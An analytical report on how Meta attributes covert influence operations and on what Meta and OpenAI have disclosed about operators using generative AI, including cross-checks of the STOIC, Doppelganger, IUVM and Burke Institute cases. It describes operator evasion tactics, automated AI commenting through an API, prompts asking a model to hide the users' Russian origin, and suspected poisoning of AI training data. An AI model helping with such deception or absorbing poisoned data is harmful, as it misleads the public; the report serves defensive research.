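# Meta's adversarial threat reports as a benchmark for attributing AI-assisted influence operations

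## How does Meta decide, and report, who is behind a covert network?

An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to sway public opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Its operators open accounts under invented names, set up pages that pose as local news outlets or citizens' groups, and use them to spread messages that readers might discount if they knew the source. Meta, called Facebook until October 2021, owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Since 2017 it has published reports on the influence operations it removes from its apps. It often includes an attribution, a public statement of who is responsible, which can be as broad as a country or as narrow as a named firm.

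In May 2024, Meta and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published reports one day apart, and two operations appeared in both. The overlap suggested that Meta's reports could be a benchmark for checking AI companies' claims about the misuse of their models. Whether they are suitable depends first on how Meta decides who is behind a network.

The term "influence operation" covers more than Meta forbids. Facebook's *Threat Report* of May 2021 defined such operations as "coordinated efforts to manipulate or corrupt public debate for a strategic goal". Read literally, that includes a good deal of ordinary campaigning. *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior*, in Columbia Journalism Review, pointed out that many posts in private groups would probably fit a definition of this kind. Meta bans a narrower category, coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB), in which networks work together,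 with fake accounts at the centre, to mislead people about who they are. Activists who all post the same slogan under their own names are not engaged in CIB, because they are not deceiving anyone about who they are.

The rule targets deception, regardless of what the accounts post. Nathaniel Gleicher, then the company's head of cybersecurity policy, explained in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) that most of the content in these campaigns is not provably false and would be acceptable political speech if it came from authentic sources. Meta can therefore remove a network without knowing who runs it, and it names the operator when it thinks it knows who that is.

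Meta has since rewritten the definition. An older version, preserved in the change log of Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy, applied only where operators "primarily seek to manipulate public debate". The current version drops that condition and refers to "false identities" instead of inauthentic accounts, so network counts from before and after the change are not strictly comparable.

### From single posts to half-yearly reports

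*Helping to Protect the US 2020 Elections* (Facebook, 2020) dates the first removals under the CIB policy to September 2017, the month in which the list of disclosures on Meta's website begins. For the next two years Facebook announced takedowns in individual posts, with titles like "Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Iran". Gleicher counted more than 50 networks in the year to October 2019 and promised a regular report. Monthly reports followed, covering February 2020 to January 2022. Some covered few networks, and the *May 2021 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (Facebook, 2021) describes only two. In April 2022 Meta moved to a quarterly Adversarial Threat Report, which also covered espionage and other abuse.

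Meta published its last quarterly issue in May 2025 and announced in August that it was changing the format. The next issue, Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2025), came out in December with two quarters of cases and a plan to publish twice a year. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) followed in March, and another issue in August. The labels on these two are misleading. The March issue is labelled "First Half 2026" on its cover, but its CIB cases are networks that Meta removed in the last quarter of 2025. The August issue is labelled "Second Half" but deals mainly with the first half of the year.

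In 2019 Gleicher promised that Meta would announce foreign and government operations when it removed them. Under the slower schedule, the Russian, Chinese and Iranian networks that Meta took down in late 2025 did not appear in its list of disclosures until the March report. Meta wrote in March that CIB is the one area where it aims to report comprehensively on what it disrupts, but on its policy page it promises to share findings only "whenever possible". Meta's latest *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) lists CIB networks from 81 countries as of August 2026, led by Russia with 53 networks, Iran with 41 and China with 14.

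### What an entry contains

The entries have kept roughly the same structure throughout. The one on Bangladesh in *Adversarial Threat Report* (Franklin, Hundley and colleagues, 2024), which covers the first quarter of 2024, is typical. Meta first states that it removed 50 Facebook accounts and 98 Pages, and that the network originated in Bangladesh and targeted people there. It then describes how fake accounts ran Pages that posed as news outlets, and how some Pages used the name of the opposition Bangladesh Nationalist Party while posting against it. Next, Meta explains that it found the network while investigating spam in the region. The attribution is a single sentence reporting "links to individuals associated with the Awami League party", which was then in government, and with a non-profit called the Center for Research and Information. The entry ends with the number of followers, about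 3.4 million, and the amount spent on advertising, about $60.

The follower count does not reliably measure influence because it can include purchased followers as well as real readers. In the same report, Franklin and colleagues describe another network that appeared to have bought likes and followers from Vietnam.

Meta also publishes threat indicators, traces such as web domains that other companies and researchers can search for. In 2024 it put them in an appendix; more recently it has posted them on GitHub, a site for sharing code and data. The appendix follows the Online Operations Kill Chain, a framework that breaks an operation into the steps its operators must take, so that defenders can look for the earliest point at which to interrupt them. In March 2026 Meta worked through an Iranian network of 294 Instagram accounts and a handful of Facebook assets in this way:

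- **Acquiring assets.** The operators obtained accounts and the means to run them. Iranian operators of this kind, Meta noted, may use clean devices and proxies, which are relay computers that make a connection seem to come from somewhere else.
- **Disguising assets.** They built a core of detailed personas, among them an American political scientist and an Albanian cartoonist, and a ring of simpler accounts to applaud them.
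- **Targeted engagement.** The core accounts reshared posts by well-known pro-Palestinian voices and tagged the authors, probably in the hope of a repost.
- **Enabling longevity.** After the takedown the operators came back with hastily made accounts that did little except comment.

Sorting evidence this way helps investigators recognise the same people when they return, or see that two clusters belong together, but it is not a method for finding out who pays those people.

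### Which evidence counts

Alex Stamos, then Facebook's chief security officer, set out the company's attribution standard in a July 2018 post, reprinted in *How Does Facebook Investigate Cyber Threats and Information Operations?* (Facebook, 2018). Facebook had just removed 32 Pages and accounts, and some of the evidence pointed towards the Internet Research Agency (IRA), the Russian organisation that Facebook had blamed for much of the abuse around the 2016 US election. Stamos declined to attribute the Pages and accounts to the IRA. To explain why, he sorted the evidence into four kinds and assessed how useful each was.

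Technical forensics are the traces an operation leaves in the company's systems. They can point to a particular group, through software or infrastructure it reuses across operations, or only to a place. Stamos was willing to base a public attribution only on this kind of evidence, and only with high confidence. But operators rent commercial servers and hijack innocent people's computers, so the owner of an IP address is often not the culprit.

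Signs of coordination between two groups are weaker evidence because they can be coincidental. They are stronger when the coordination involves something secret, so one group's possession of stolen data before anyone has published it is much stronger evidence than a friendly public exchange. In the July case, a known IRA account had been an administrator of one of the Pages. Stamos thought this was insufficient evidence, since genuine political groups had also interacted with IRA content.

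An operation's methods, which security specialists call tactics, techniques and procedures, can suggest a known actor. They can also mislead, because others can copy them, and Facebook had helped to publicise how the IRA worked. Stamos was willing to compare methods in public but not to name anyone based on methods alone.

The last kind is political motive, or who would want such an operation. Stamos ruled it out altogether for Facebook, arguing that a company has no signals intelligence or human sources and should not comment on what a state is trying to achieve.

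Motive is often the most accessible clue to a network's sponsor, so a company that sets it aside will be better at identifying the operators than the sponsor behind them. But Meta has sometimes commented on motive. In December 2025, it attributed a long-running campaign known as Endless Mayfly to the International Union of Virtual Media, an Iranian propaganda group under US sanctions, and said the content fitted Iran's foreign policy aims.

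But the rest of that case is close to what Stamos had asked for, and Meta published far more of it than usual. The campaign's websites relied for years on one small Iranian hosting provider. Many moved to new addresses at the same time in early 2024, which exposed their connection. They also shared analytics tags (code that counts visitors), plugins and page footers. Searches for this rare combination turned up an Iranian web designer who had operated a core part of the network that Facebook removed in 2018.

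### Operation, operator and sponsor

An attribution can combine three claims that need different evidence. The first is that a set of accounts forms a single operation. The second is that a particular operator, a person or firm, runs it. The third is that a particular sponsor, such as a government, party or client, ordered or paid for it. Stamos distinguished the operator from the sponsor in 2018. Four networks in Meta's report for the first quarter of 2024 show how far the company went on each claim.

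| Network | Main assets removed | Operator | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting Moldova and Madagascar | 1,326 Facebook accounts, 80 Pages | Not named; origin unknown | Not named |
| Iran | 22 Facebook and 23 Instagram accounts | Not named; origin in Iran | Not named |
| Croatia | 104 Facebook accounts, 39 Pages | Links to individuals associated with a party's youth wing | Not named |
| Israel | 510 Facebook accounts, 32 Instagram accounts | Links to STOIC, a marketing firm in Tel Aviv | Not named |

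The network aimed at Moldova and Madagascar was by far the largest of the four, and Meta declined to attribute it to a country. Its operators had hidden behind proxies in Lithuania and in Transnistria, a breakaway region of Moldova. Franklin and colleagues reported those locations without treating them as the origin. They also reported whom the posts favoured, including a candidate for president of Madagascar, but drew no conclusion about a sponsor. Both choices fit the 2018 standard. Although they named neither a country nor a sponsor, they were confident that the clusters belonged to one operation, because the operators had made mistakes that connected them.

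Meta went one step further with the Iranian network, but named only Iran as its origin. The accounts posed as Israelis from opposing camps, including far-right supporters and young liberal women, and the operators hid their location fairly consistently. Meta did not say that the Iranian state was responsible, though a reader may well assume it was.

The accounts in the Croatian entry praised the governing party, the HDZ, under posts by news outlets and politicians. Meta linked them to people associated with the party's youth organisation. This finding is about who operated the accounts, and it does not establish whether the party leadership ordered the work, tolerated it or knew nothing of it.

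Stamos described state involvement more precisely, using a scale from the scholar Jason Healey with ten steps of government responsibility, from "state-prohibited" to "state-integrated". Stamos put Russian military intelligence's 2016 hacking at the top, and reported that most observers placed the IRA between "state-encouraged" and "state-ordered". None of the four entries uses such a scale.

Meta's rules once treated networks differently depending on who sponsored them. The 2019 policy reserved the broadest penalties for CIB "conducted on behalf of a government entity or by a foreign actor". A later version had a separate category for operations attributable to a government. The current version has only "Foreign Interference", which applies when the operators are in a different country from their audience. To enforce that rule, Meta needs to know where the operators are, but not who sponsors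 them.

Meta still makes claims about sponsors, but it usually hedges them. In December 2025 it described freelance social media managers in several African countries who were "likely working on behalf of individuals in Russia". Part of the evidence was that they ran identical or nearly identical advertisements, often within two days of one another, with the same odd spellings to get past filters. This is good evidence that the managers were centrally directed, but much weaker evidence of who directed them. In August 2026 Meta linked another network to individuals in Israel and assessed that they were probably working for several clients, whom it did not name.

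### What outsiders cannot check

Meta seldom publishes the links it relies on. In most entries it reports that it "found links" to someone, without specifying whether they were a shared device, a payment or a careless login. Its published case for secrecy is mainly about timing. Chad Greene, Facebook's director of security, explained in August 2018 that while investigators are still learning about an adversary, they will probably delay any step that might tip it off and prompt it to change course. The same reasoning applies to publishing the evidence afterwards, because operators can stop leaving a trace once they know about it. The worry is realistic, since the operators of the HDZ network changed the names and profile pictures of their fake accounts after the Croatian organisation Gong exposed part of the network.

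Outsiders can look up the published domains and their hosting records, and could in principle retrace much of the Endless Mayfly case. Researchers whom Meta has vetted can also study previously public posts from removed networks in its Influence Operations Research Archive. This material can support the claim that accounts belonged to one operation, but it is less help in identifying the operator, because the traces that tie an account to a person mostly stay inside the company. Stamos made a similar point in a First Draft interview, *Facebook's ex-security chief on disinformation campaigns*. He said that influence operations use platforms the way they were designed to be used, so there is no malware for others to analyse, and almost nobody except the companies has the technical data.

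Meta usually discloses what led it to a network, but not necessarily how it identified who was behind it or whether it had outside help. Gleicher wrote in November 2018 that tips from governments and police can help the company attribute activity, and Facebook's conclusion about Russian military intelligence rested partly on information from the US government. When a government later agrees with Meta, a reader may not be able to tell whether the two reached their conclusions separately.

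The entries also don't normally state how sure Meta is. None of the four from 2024 gives a confidence level for its attribution. Stamos's standard implies a high one, but he did not define it, and the phrase "we found links to individuals associated with" could cover both strong and fairly weak evidence. In March 2026, Meta attributed one network "with high confidence" to Ruposters, a news aggregator in Moscow. In the same issue, it attributed another to the public relations wing of Pakistan's military without giving a confidence level.

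## What have Meta's reports said about generative AI?

Meta's earliest findings on generative AI, software that produces text, images or video on request, concern fake profile photos. Since 2019 it has tracked photos made with a generative adversarial network (GAN), an image technique older than today's chatbots that can produce a portrait of someone who does not exist. In OPB's *AI-generated fake faces have become a hallmark of online influence operations* (2022), Ben Nimmo, then at Meta, said these photos appeal to influence operations because nobody will complain that the face is theirs and because they are harder to trace than stolen photos. Meta said in 2022 that more than two-thirds of the influence operations it had removed that year used GAN photos.

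The next case involved video. In its *Q3 2023 Adversarial Threat Report* (2023), Meta mentioned the research firm Graphika's finding that Spamouflage, a Chinese operation, had used AI-generated newsreaders. Franklin and colleagues recalled the case in May 2024 and wrote that others had quickly identified and exposed these early attempts.

### The verdicts of 2024

In that May 2024 report, Franklin and colleagues also wrote that, overall, they had not yet seen "novel GenAI-driven tactics that would impede our ability to disrupt" the networks behind them. They had seen AI-generated photos, newsreader videos and text, but no broader trend of photorealistic fakes of politicians. A Chinese network aimed at Sikhs around the world had shared posters, probably AI-generated, for an invented protest movement called Operation K. STOIC's network had posted comments that were probably AI-written, many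 of them unrelated to the posts they answered.

The wording changed three months later, in August 2024, when Franklin and colleagues acknowledged that generative AI gave operators some benefit, but "only incremental productivity and content-generation gains". Their fullest example was a Russian network that ran fictitious news sites, including one called Euro Top News that posed as a British outlet. The sites published many stories that looked like AI summaries of articles from Fox News, Deutsche Welle and other outlets. The operators credited the stories to invented journalists, often with GAN portraits, and posted videos of AI newsreaders on YouTube. About 300 accounts followed the network's Facebook Pages. Doppelganger also used AI images, probably to keep its visuals unique and so avoid automated detection.

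In December 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, reviewed the year's elections. Government Technology quoted the main figure: AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up "less than 1 percent of all fact-checked misinformation". The figure counts ratings by fact-checkers, so it doesn't measure how much covert networks used AI. Gleicher had pointed out in 2019 that most posts in covert campaigns are not provably false, so fact-checkers would have little reason to rate them. As worded, the denominator also seems to include misinformation on every subject, which would make the share smaller.

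Clegg addressed covert networks separately. According to Silicon Republic's *Meta claims AI content made up less than 1pc of election misinformation*, Meta had removed about 20 new covert networks that year. Carrier Management (2024) reported Clegg's view that such networks had largely failed to build an audience or to use AI effectively. His view is compatible with widespread use of AI, since operators can adopt a tool that does little for them.

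### From testing to routine use

In December 2025 Meta gave generative AI its own chapter, writing that it had "yet to see AI enable a step change" in operators' ability to evade detection. But it thought AI was changing how they worked. It said campaigns that once needed cartoonists, designers, writers and translators could now do without them, and many of the networks it removed were at least testing AI. Its example was a domestic Indian network of 59 Facebook accounts, 11 Pages and 152 Instagram accounts, whose operators used AI for profile pictures, biographies, images, captions and comments. Meta also raised a newer worry, data poisoning, in which someone plants material for AI developers to collect and train on. Several research organisations suspected Portal Kombat, a Russia-linked group of news sites, of this, and Meta was blocking those sites from its own training data.

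The Pakistani case of March 2026 was the most varied use of AI that Meta had described in these reports. Meta removed 23 Facebook accounts, 8 Pages and 14 Instagram accounts, which it attributed to Inter-Services Public Relations, the military's media wing. The accounts posed as journalists, activists and other people from Balochistan, and many of them promoted a blog called The Balochistan Diaries. The network spent about $3,000 on advertising, and about 64,000 accounts followed its Pages. The operators used AI in several ways:

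- to identify potential targets;
- to write posts, comments and web articles in languages including English and Urdu;
- to create photorealistic "journalists" for video interviews;
- to develop and promote the blog's website.

The operators had a wide choice of AI tools, but for profile pictures, which had been the most common use of AI, they used stolen photos of real people in regional dress.

By August 2026, Meta was calling AI "a near-standard component" of influence operations. It wrote that it had identified some use of generative AI in every coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) network it had disrupted and included in its report.

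Meta has described influence operators who now generate entire personas, including the photo, videos of the same invented person talking, a biography and even research articles to back it up. Previously, an operator might have put only a GAN-generated face on an otherwise thin profile. Meta's example was a Russian network built around a fake think tank, the International Burke Institute.

Meta also reported the use of AI for automation by an Israeli network for hire, which had 215 Facebook accounts, 4 Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts. Its main accounts posed as local news sources, religious organisations and activists in several countries, including France, Togo and Angola. Before France's 2026 municipal elections, some of these accounts criticised candidates and spread claims about the "Islamization" of the country. Around the main accounts, the operators ran clusters of automated accounts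 connected to an AI provider's API, an interface through which one program can send requests to another. The software could request a comment that fitted a particular post and publish it without anyone writing it. The operators called this arrangement "Mother-Child".

These comments were relevant to the posts they replied to, whereas many of STOIC's in 2024 were obviously not. Two networks are too few to show a general improvement. About 248,000 accounts followed at least one of the Israeli network's Instagram accounts, but Meta did not estimate how many of those followers were real people.

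The last trend was usable AI-generated video. Russian, Iranian and commercial operators used it for talking heads, animations and advertisements. In a network that Meta linked to ANO Dialog, a Russian state-linked organisation, the people in the videos consistently matched their profile photos. Meta could still use forensic analysis to identify most of the AI video it reviewed.

### How far the counts support a trend

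The entries on individual networks allow a rough check. The table covers the new networks in five reports, but not the separate updates on Doppelganger and its offshoots.

| Report | New networks | Any AI use described | AI use beyond profile photos | Case opened on an outside lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| August 2024 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| December 2025 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
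| March 2026 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| August 2026 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 1 |

The August 2026 row does not match Meta's "every one", because two of the nine entries don't mention AI. One covers a network run from France and Spain, and the other covers a Russian network active in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Meta may have found AI profile photos in these networks and left them out of the entries. The mismatch is larger in the December 2025 row. Meta wrote that many networks were at least testing AI, but described it in only one of seven entries. The entries evidently leave out some of what investigators noticed.

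Even if every network in the August 2026 report did use AI, the change from four of six in May 2024 to nine of nine is weak evidence that AI use grew. Only two of the 15 networks would have not used AI, and a random draw of six from the 15, matching the number in the May 2024 report, would include both of them one time in seven.

The definition of AI use matters more. If GAN photos count, two-thirds of operations used AI in May 2024, about the same share as Meta had reported for the operations it removed in 2022. These figures fit poorly with Meta's later accounts. In December 2025 it gave GAN photos as an example of "rare, ad hoc" early use, and in August 2026 it described AI content as having been an occasional tactic of the best-resourced operators. But the Croatian network of 2024 also used GAN faces, and it spent only about $20 on advertising.

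The four earlier reports describe uses of AI other than profile photos in 7 of 25 networks, and the August 2026 report describes them in 7 of 9. That difference is harder to attribute to chance and probably reflects a real increase. Some of it may be because Meta was looking more closely, since it was writing a special section on AI-enabled operations for the August 2026 report and had more reason to record each instance.

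### What Meta can see

Meta sees the posts, the accounts and the technical traces they leave on its apps, but not what an operator typed into another company's chatbot. When it calls a comment "likely AI-generated", it is usually judging from the finished text or image, and such judgments can be unreliable. In the summary of their May 2024 report, Franklin and colleagues described the Operation K posters as probably AI-generated, but in the entry on the same network they wrote that its images had probably come from either photo editing or AI. As generators improve, investigators will presumably miss more of their output, so a count based on visible signs could understate AI use.

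Some details must have come from other sources. Meta could not normally have learned from posts that the Pakistani operators used AI to pick targets, or from Instagram comments that the Israeli operators had a private name for their method. Meta does not explain how it learned either fact, though the inquiry into the Pakistani operation began with information from an unnamed industry peer.

Meta does not name the model that produced a network's content in any of the five reports. It comes closest in cases involving OpenAI, such as a Russian network targeting Africa in the March 2026 report. Meta passed its findings to OpenAI, which found the same network among its own users and removed it. For the Israeli network, Meta mentions only "one AI-platform's API".

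The gap includes Meta's own models. In December 2025 Meta explicitly left misuse of its AI products out of the report and said it expected to cover it later. In August 2026 it published an analysis of about a month of flagged prompts to its assistant, Meta AI, but the analysis covered only cyber misuse, such as requests for code that exploits software flaws. Readers therefore cannot tell whether covert networks use Meta AI. Anyone can also download versions of Meta's Llama models, and Meta cannot monitor prompts to copies that run on other people's computers.

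### Does behavioral detection still work?

Meta has consistently concluded that AI has not defeated behavioral detection, the practice of finding networks by how accounts act and connect rather than by what they post. As evidence, it noted in August 2026 that it had identified the period's networks through behavioral signals, technical indicators and network analysis.

This evidence comes only from networks that Meta caught. If 100 networks were using AI well, Meta could truthfully report that behavior gave away the ones it caught, whether it caught 90 or ten. The cases establish that AI does not make a network undetectable, but they cannot establish what share escapes. They can support the May 2024 wording, that Meta had not *seen* tactics that impede it, but not the August 2026 wording, "remain effective".

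Meta's argument that a chatbot can improve a comment but does not hide that one device runs 50 accounts does not depend on the sample. It is a good reason to expect behavioral detection to keep working as the writing improves. It is less reassuring about automation, because some behavioral clues depend on the text. Meta noticed scripting in a network run from Ukraine and Bulgaria partly because different accounts posted identical narratives within moments of one another. Software that rewrites each post would remove part of that clue. In its chapter on fraud, Meta also acknowledged that dormant accounts produce none of the behavioral signals its usual classifiers need. It found about 575,000 of them partly because their Hindi names were combinations a native speaker would be unlikely to use, a kind of mistake a language model could help avoid.

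How long networks survive before removal would be a better test, but Meta seldom gives start dates. The March 2026 report has three useful ones, all for networks removed in the last quarter of 2025. The Russian network in Africa, which used AI, had begun in August 2025. Two networks with no reported AI use had been running longer, one since early 2025 and the other since 2022. This slightly supports Meta's position, but three cases prove little, and the comparison leaves out any AI-assisted networks that remain undetected.

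Leads from outsiders partly correct this problem, because they add networks that Meta had not fully uncovered itself. Six of the 34 networks in the table came from such leads, provided by the Croatian organisation Gong, the research group DFRLab, the newspaper Le Monde, the FBI, OpenAI and the unnamed industry peer. All six used AI, compared with 14 of the other 28. This could be because AI helped networks hide from Meta, but the evidence for that is weak, because three of the six used AI only for GAN photos, and OpenAI will naturally find networks that use its models. Meta also had not missed these networks completely. For example, its automated systems had disabled many of STOIC's accounts before investigators connected them.

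Outside leads could also be used to estimate the share of networks Meta misses. If outsiders independently found ten networks and Meta already knew of eight, it would be catching roughly 80% of the kind that outsiders can find. Meta credits outsiders when their information opens a case, but it does not publish how often a tip concerns a network it was already investigating. Without that number, the six leads show that Meta misses some networks, but not what share. They also leave out any network that runs a downloaded model, which AI companies can't monitor, and posts plausibly enough that no journalist or researcher investigates it.

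## When Meta and OpenAI named the same operations, did each confirm the other?

Meta can see what a covert network does on its apps, and OpenAI can see what people type into ChatGPT. If both companies trace a network to the same firm, that should be better evidence than either company's attribution alone. This seemed to have happened twice in May 2024. Franklin and colleagues published Meta's report on 29 May, and OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024) followed a day later. Of the five operations OpenAI described, STOIC and Doppelganger have their own entries in Meta's report, and the Chinese operation Spamouflage appears there only in a footnote.

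The value of the agreement depends on whether each company identified the operator independently. Suppose, for illustration, that each names the wrong operator one time in ten. If they work independently, both will be wrong in about one case in a hundred, and they will name the same wrong operator even less often. If one company takes the name from the other, the chance of error stays at one in ten, however many reports repeat that name.

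### STOIC

OpenAI nicknamed STOIC's operation Zero Zeno, with "Zeno" for the founder of Stoic philosophy and "Zero" for the very low engagement the operation's posts received.

| | Meta, 29 May 2024 | OpenAI, 30 May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts removed | 510 Facebook accounts, 11 Pages, one Group, 32 Instagram accounts | A cluster of ChatGPT accounts, number not given |
| Operator | "found links to STOIC" | "operated by STOIC" |
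| Evidence of AI use | Comments judged likely to be AI-generated | Posts matching text that its models had produced |
| Audiences | Mainly the United States and Canada | Canada, the United States and Israel, then India |
| Websites listed | Four | The same four |
| Outside research credited | DFRLab | DFRLab |

The companies were clearly looking at the same operation. Both list the websites Nonagenda, UFNews, UC4Canada and The Good Samaritan, and both noticed that many replies had nothing to do with the posts above them. OpenAI cites a comment about Qatar "buying up" America, posted under a remark about Donald Trump's taste in music. But the matching websites don't show that the companies found the operation independently. The fake accounts linked to the sites in public comments, so anyone who had found the accounts could have found the sites.

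OpenAI had much better evidence of AI use. Meta had to judge from the finished comments, whereas OpenAI could compare public posts with the text its models had generated. OpenAI found accounts that posted its models' output repeatedly, which is less likely to be a coincidence than a single match on a short comment. It also saw requests that left no trace on social media. The operators asked for invented personas of a given age, gender and location, and tried to research Israelis who had commented publicly on the Histadrut, Israel's trade union organisation. The models refused to supply personal information. This evidence supports Meta's suspicion that the operation used AI, although OpenAI's examples come from Instagram and X, and Meta was describing comments on Facebook Pages.

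OpenAI also saw more of the firm's activity. It found a campaign against Qatari investment in the United States, Hebrew posts praising the Histadrut's leaders and, from early May, comments attacking India's governing party, the BJP. It interrupted some of the activity aimed at India within a day of its start, and saw signs that the firm was preparing a campaign in Ghana. Meta mentions none of these. Some accounts that had posted about Canada later switched to India or the Histadrut, which is a good reason to treat the campaigns as one operation.

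The agreement about who ran the network is harder to assess. OpenAI names STOIC more firmly than Meta does but offers no more evidence. It reports that the accounts were operated from Israel but does not explain how it traced them to the firm. Meta's "links" could mean as little as one employee, though Meta was sure enough to ban STOIC and send it a cease-and-desist letter. Presumably each company had evidence in its own records, such as a payment or an email address. Since neither has published it, outsiders cannot tell whether the companies identified STOIC separately or one told the other. Neither company names a client.

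Both companies also drew on the same outside research. In February 2024, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) reported on suspicious accounts on X amplifying allegations against UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. According to Franklin and colleagues, Meta read this and looked for related activity on its own apps. In March, while Meta was still investigating, DFRLab published a second article, about content aimed at Canadians, that covered part of the same network. OpenAI credits the March article and illustrates its own case with an account from the activity DFRLab had identified. Both companies therefore relied partly on the same researchers to group these accounts together. The link to STOIC probably doesn't depend on DFRLab's work, because Meta presents it as a result of its own investigation.

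### Doppelganger

For Doppelganger, OpenAI banned four clusters of ChatGPT accounts, each with its own job:

- writing short comments in five languages for X and the meme site 9GAG;
- translating articles from Russian into English and French, many of them for the website Reliable Recent News;
- writing and correcting articles for a French-language website;
- turning articles from a German website, Grenzezank, into short posts for a Facebook Group and Page of the same name.

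In each case OpenAI traced the text to a website that earlier investigators had already attributed to Doppelganger. It credits EU DisinfoLab (a Brussels research group), Meta and Microsoft with detailed descriptions of the operation. OpenAI therefore established that people who supplied these sites used ChatGPT, but it relied on others to identify whose sites they were. Meta had attributed Doppelganger to two Russian companies in December 2022. OpenAI did not test that attribution or even name the companies, so its report would not have exposed an error in it.

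OpenAI had some decent evidence of its own for a Russian origin, though none that identified a company. The translators worked from what seemed to be original Russian articles, and the commenters reached ChatGPT through a service that helped people in Russia get around OpenAI's ban on users there.

The Grenzezank Group and Page seem to conflict with Meta's account. Franklin and colleagues wrote that there were "no fictitious brands present on our apps" and that Doppelganger had stopped trying to share links by April. OpenAI's report covers about three months of work and does not date the Group and Page, so the posts may have come before the change Meta described, or Meta may already have removed the assets. Either could reconcile the two accounts, but the reports don't give the dates needed to check. Meta may also have missed a small Page. That would weaken its claim to have driven these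 tactics off its apps, but not its claim about who was responsible.

Meta was puzzled that Doppelganger kept updating its websites after it had stopped promoting them on Facebook, and Franklin and colleagues guessed that visitors were coming from other services. OpenAI's findings help to explain the updates, because it found comments on X with links that redirected to those sites. Typical posts had around 1,000 shares but no likes or replies, which OpenAI took as a sign of fake amplification, so there may not have been many real visitors.

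The two reports do not corroborate each other on Doppelganger's use of AI. The six-page section on the operation in Meta's May report does not mention AI. The AI images that Meta reported in August 2024 were a different use of AI, because the four clusters OpenAI described had produced text, and OpenAI's models had refused their requests for cartoons of European politicians.

### How separate were the two investigations?

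Meta and OpenAI both drew on DFRLab's work, and they also exchange information. OpenAI wrote in May 2024 that it had shared threat indicators with industry peers, without naming them. Meta could have been one of them and could have known what OpenAI had found before either report came out. OpenAI's report lists only one author, Ben Nimmo, who had been at Meta in 2022. OpenAI also sorts its indicators by the same kill chain as Meta. Investigators who share methods are likely to look for the same traces and miss the same ones, though none of this makes the conclusions wrong.

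OpenAI's report on Spamouflage repeated attributions that Meta and the FBI had already made. It cited Meta for linking the operation to "individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement" and the FBI for linking some of its accounts to a unit of China's Ministry of Public Security. OpenAI did not claim to have identified the operators itself, so its report is not a third source for the attribution alongside Meta and the FBI.

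Even so, OpenAI's logs contained two new clues. One group of users generated praise in Chinese for a visit to Uzbekistan by China's minister of public security, a subject Spamouflage was not known to have covered. Another user asked for help with what looked like a test for members of the Chinese Communist Party. The test is a weak clue because the party has tens of millions of members. The praise for the minister is more interesting because few people outside the ministry would have much reason to commission it. Meta could not have seen either request on its own apps, and both fit the existing attribution.

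The separate evidence comes from each company's private logs. Meta can see which devices log in to an account, who manages a Page and who pays for its advertisements. OpenAI can see the language of the prompts, the unused drafts and how an account connects to its service. An operator who hides well from one company may be careless with the other. If each company traced the operation to STOIC from its own logs, the attribution is strong, even though DFRLab had pointed both towards the same accounts. But neither company has published the log evidence that would show whether this happened.

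### The Iranian websites

OpenAI's May 2024 report also covered the International Union of Virtual Media (IUVM), the Iranian propaganda group to which Meta later attributed Endless Mayfly. Users wrote and proofread English and French articles for IUVM's website with OpenAI's models. They also generated tags for the articles, and at least once the published tags included the model's reply to the request. Attribution was fairly simple because the website carried the group's name.

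In August 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft reported other Iranian activity, known as Storm-2035, which OpenAI treated as a separate case. Meta connected the two cases in stages. In May 2025, following a lead from Google's threat analysts, it removed 17 Facebook accounts, 22 Pages and 21 Instagram accounts aimed at Azeri speakers in Azerbaijan and Turkey. Meta reported links to Storm-2035 but did not describe them or name an operator. In December 2025 it identified the activity that OpenAI and Microsoft had reported around the 2024 US election as part of Endless Mayfly, which it attributed to IUVM.

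Meta's published technical evidence for this varies in strength. A shared hosting provider is weak evidence of a connection by itself, since even a small provider has unrelated customers. The websites' simultaneous move to new addresses in early 2024 is better evidence, unless the provider moved all its customers at once. Meta interpreted the move as an attempt to hide infrastructure that others had already identified. It also noted that the sites later spread across more hosts, which fits that interpretation.

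The analytics tags are stronger evidence. A tag normally contains the identifier of the account that receives the visitor figures, so the same person usually receives the figures for two sites with the same tag. But someone who copies a site's template can also copy its tag by accident. Plugins and page footers are too common to mean much alone, and they count here only because the combination was so rare.

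The most persuasive part of the case is the Iranian web designer, who connects the newest websites to the network that Facebook removed in 2018. But web designers reuse their own work for different clients, so the shared code could mean only that one person built sites for two customers. Meta says the designer operated part of the 2018 network and did not merely build websites for it, which weakens this objection but does not establish who the designer was working for in 2024.

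This is good evidence that the websites belonged to a single operation, but weaker evidence that IUVM ran it. Meta writes that several lines of internal and public evidence support the attribution, but its report does not explain how it linked the web designer to IUVM.

OpenAI did not confirm that step either. Meta relied on OpenAI's description of the 2024 activity, then drew a conclusion that OpenAI had not drawn. OpenAI could test that conclusion by comparing the ChatGPT accounts in its two Iranian cases. Shared devices, payments or working habits would support it much better than another report repeating the name.

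### The International Burke Institute

In August 2026 OpenAI passed information directly to Meta in a case concerning the International Burke Institute, the supposed Israeli think tank at the centre of a Russian network that Meta removed. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) gives the fuller account. ChatGPT users wrote their prompts in Russian, connected through VPNs (services that disguise a user's location) and asked the model to remove any linguistic clues that they were Russian. They used it mainly for social media posts promoting the institute.

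Another clue was an article on the institute's website that referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". Germans call it the traffic-light coalition, after its parties' colours, and *svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages. The word alone doesn't single out Russia, but the prompts make Russia much more likely. OpenAI also checked 36 articles linked to the institute's listed experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. It concluded that the accounts "very likely originated in Russia".

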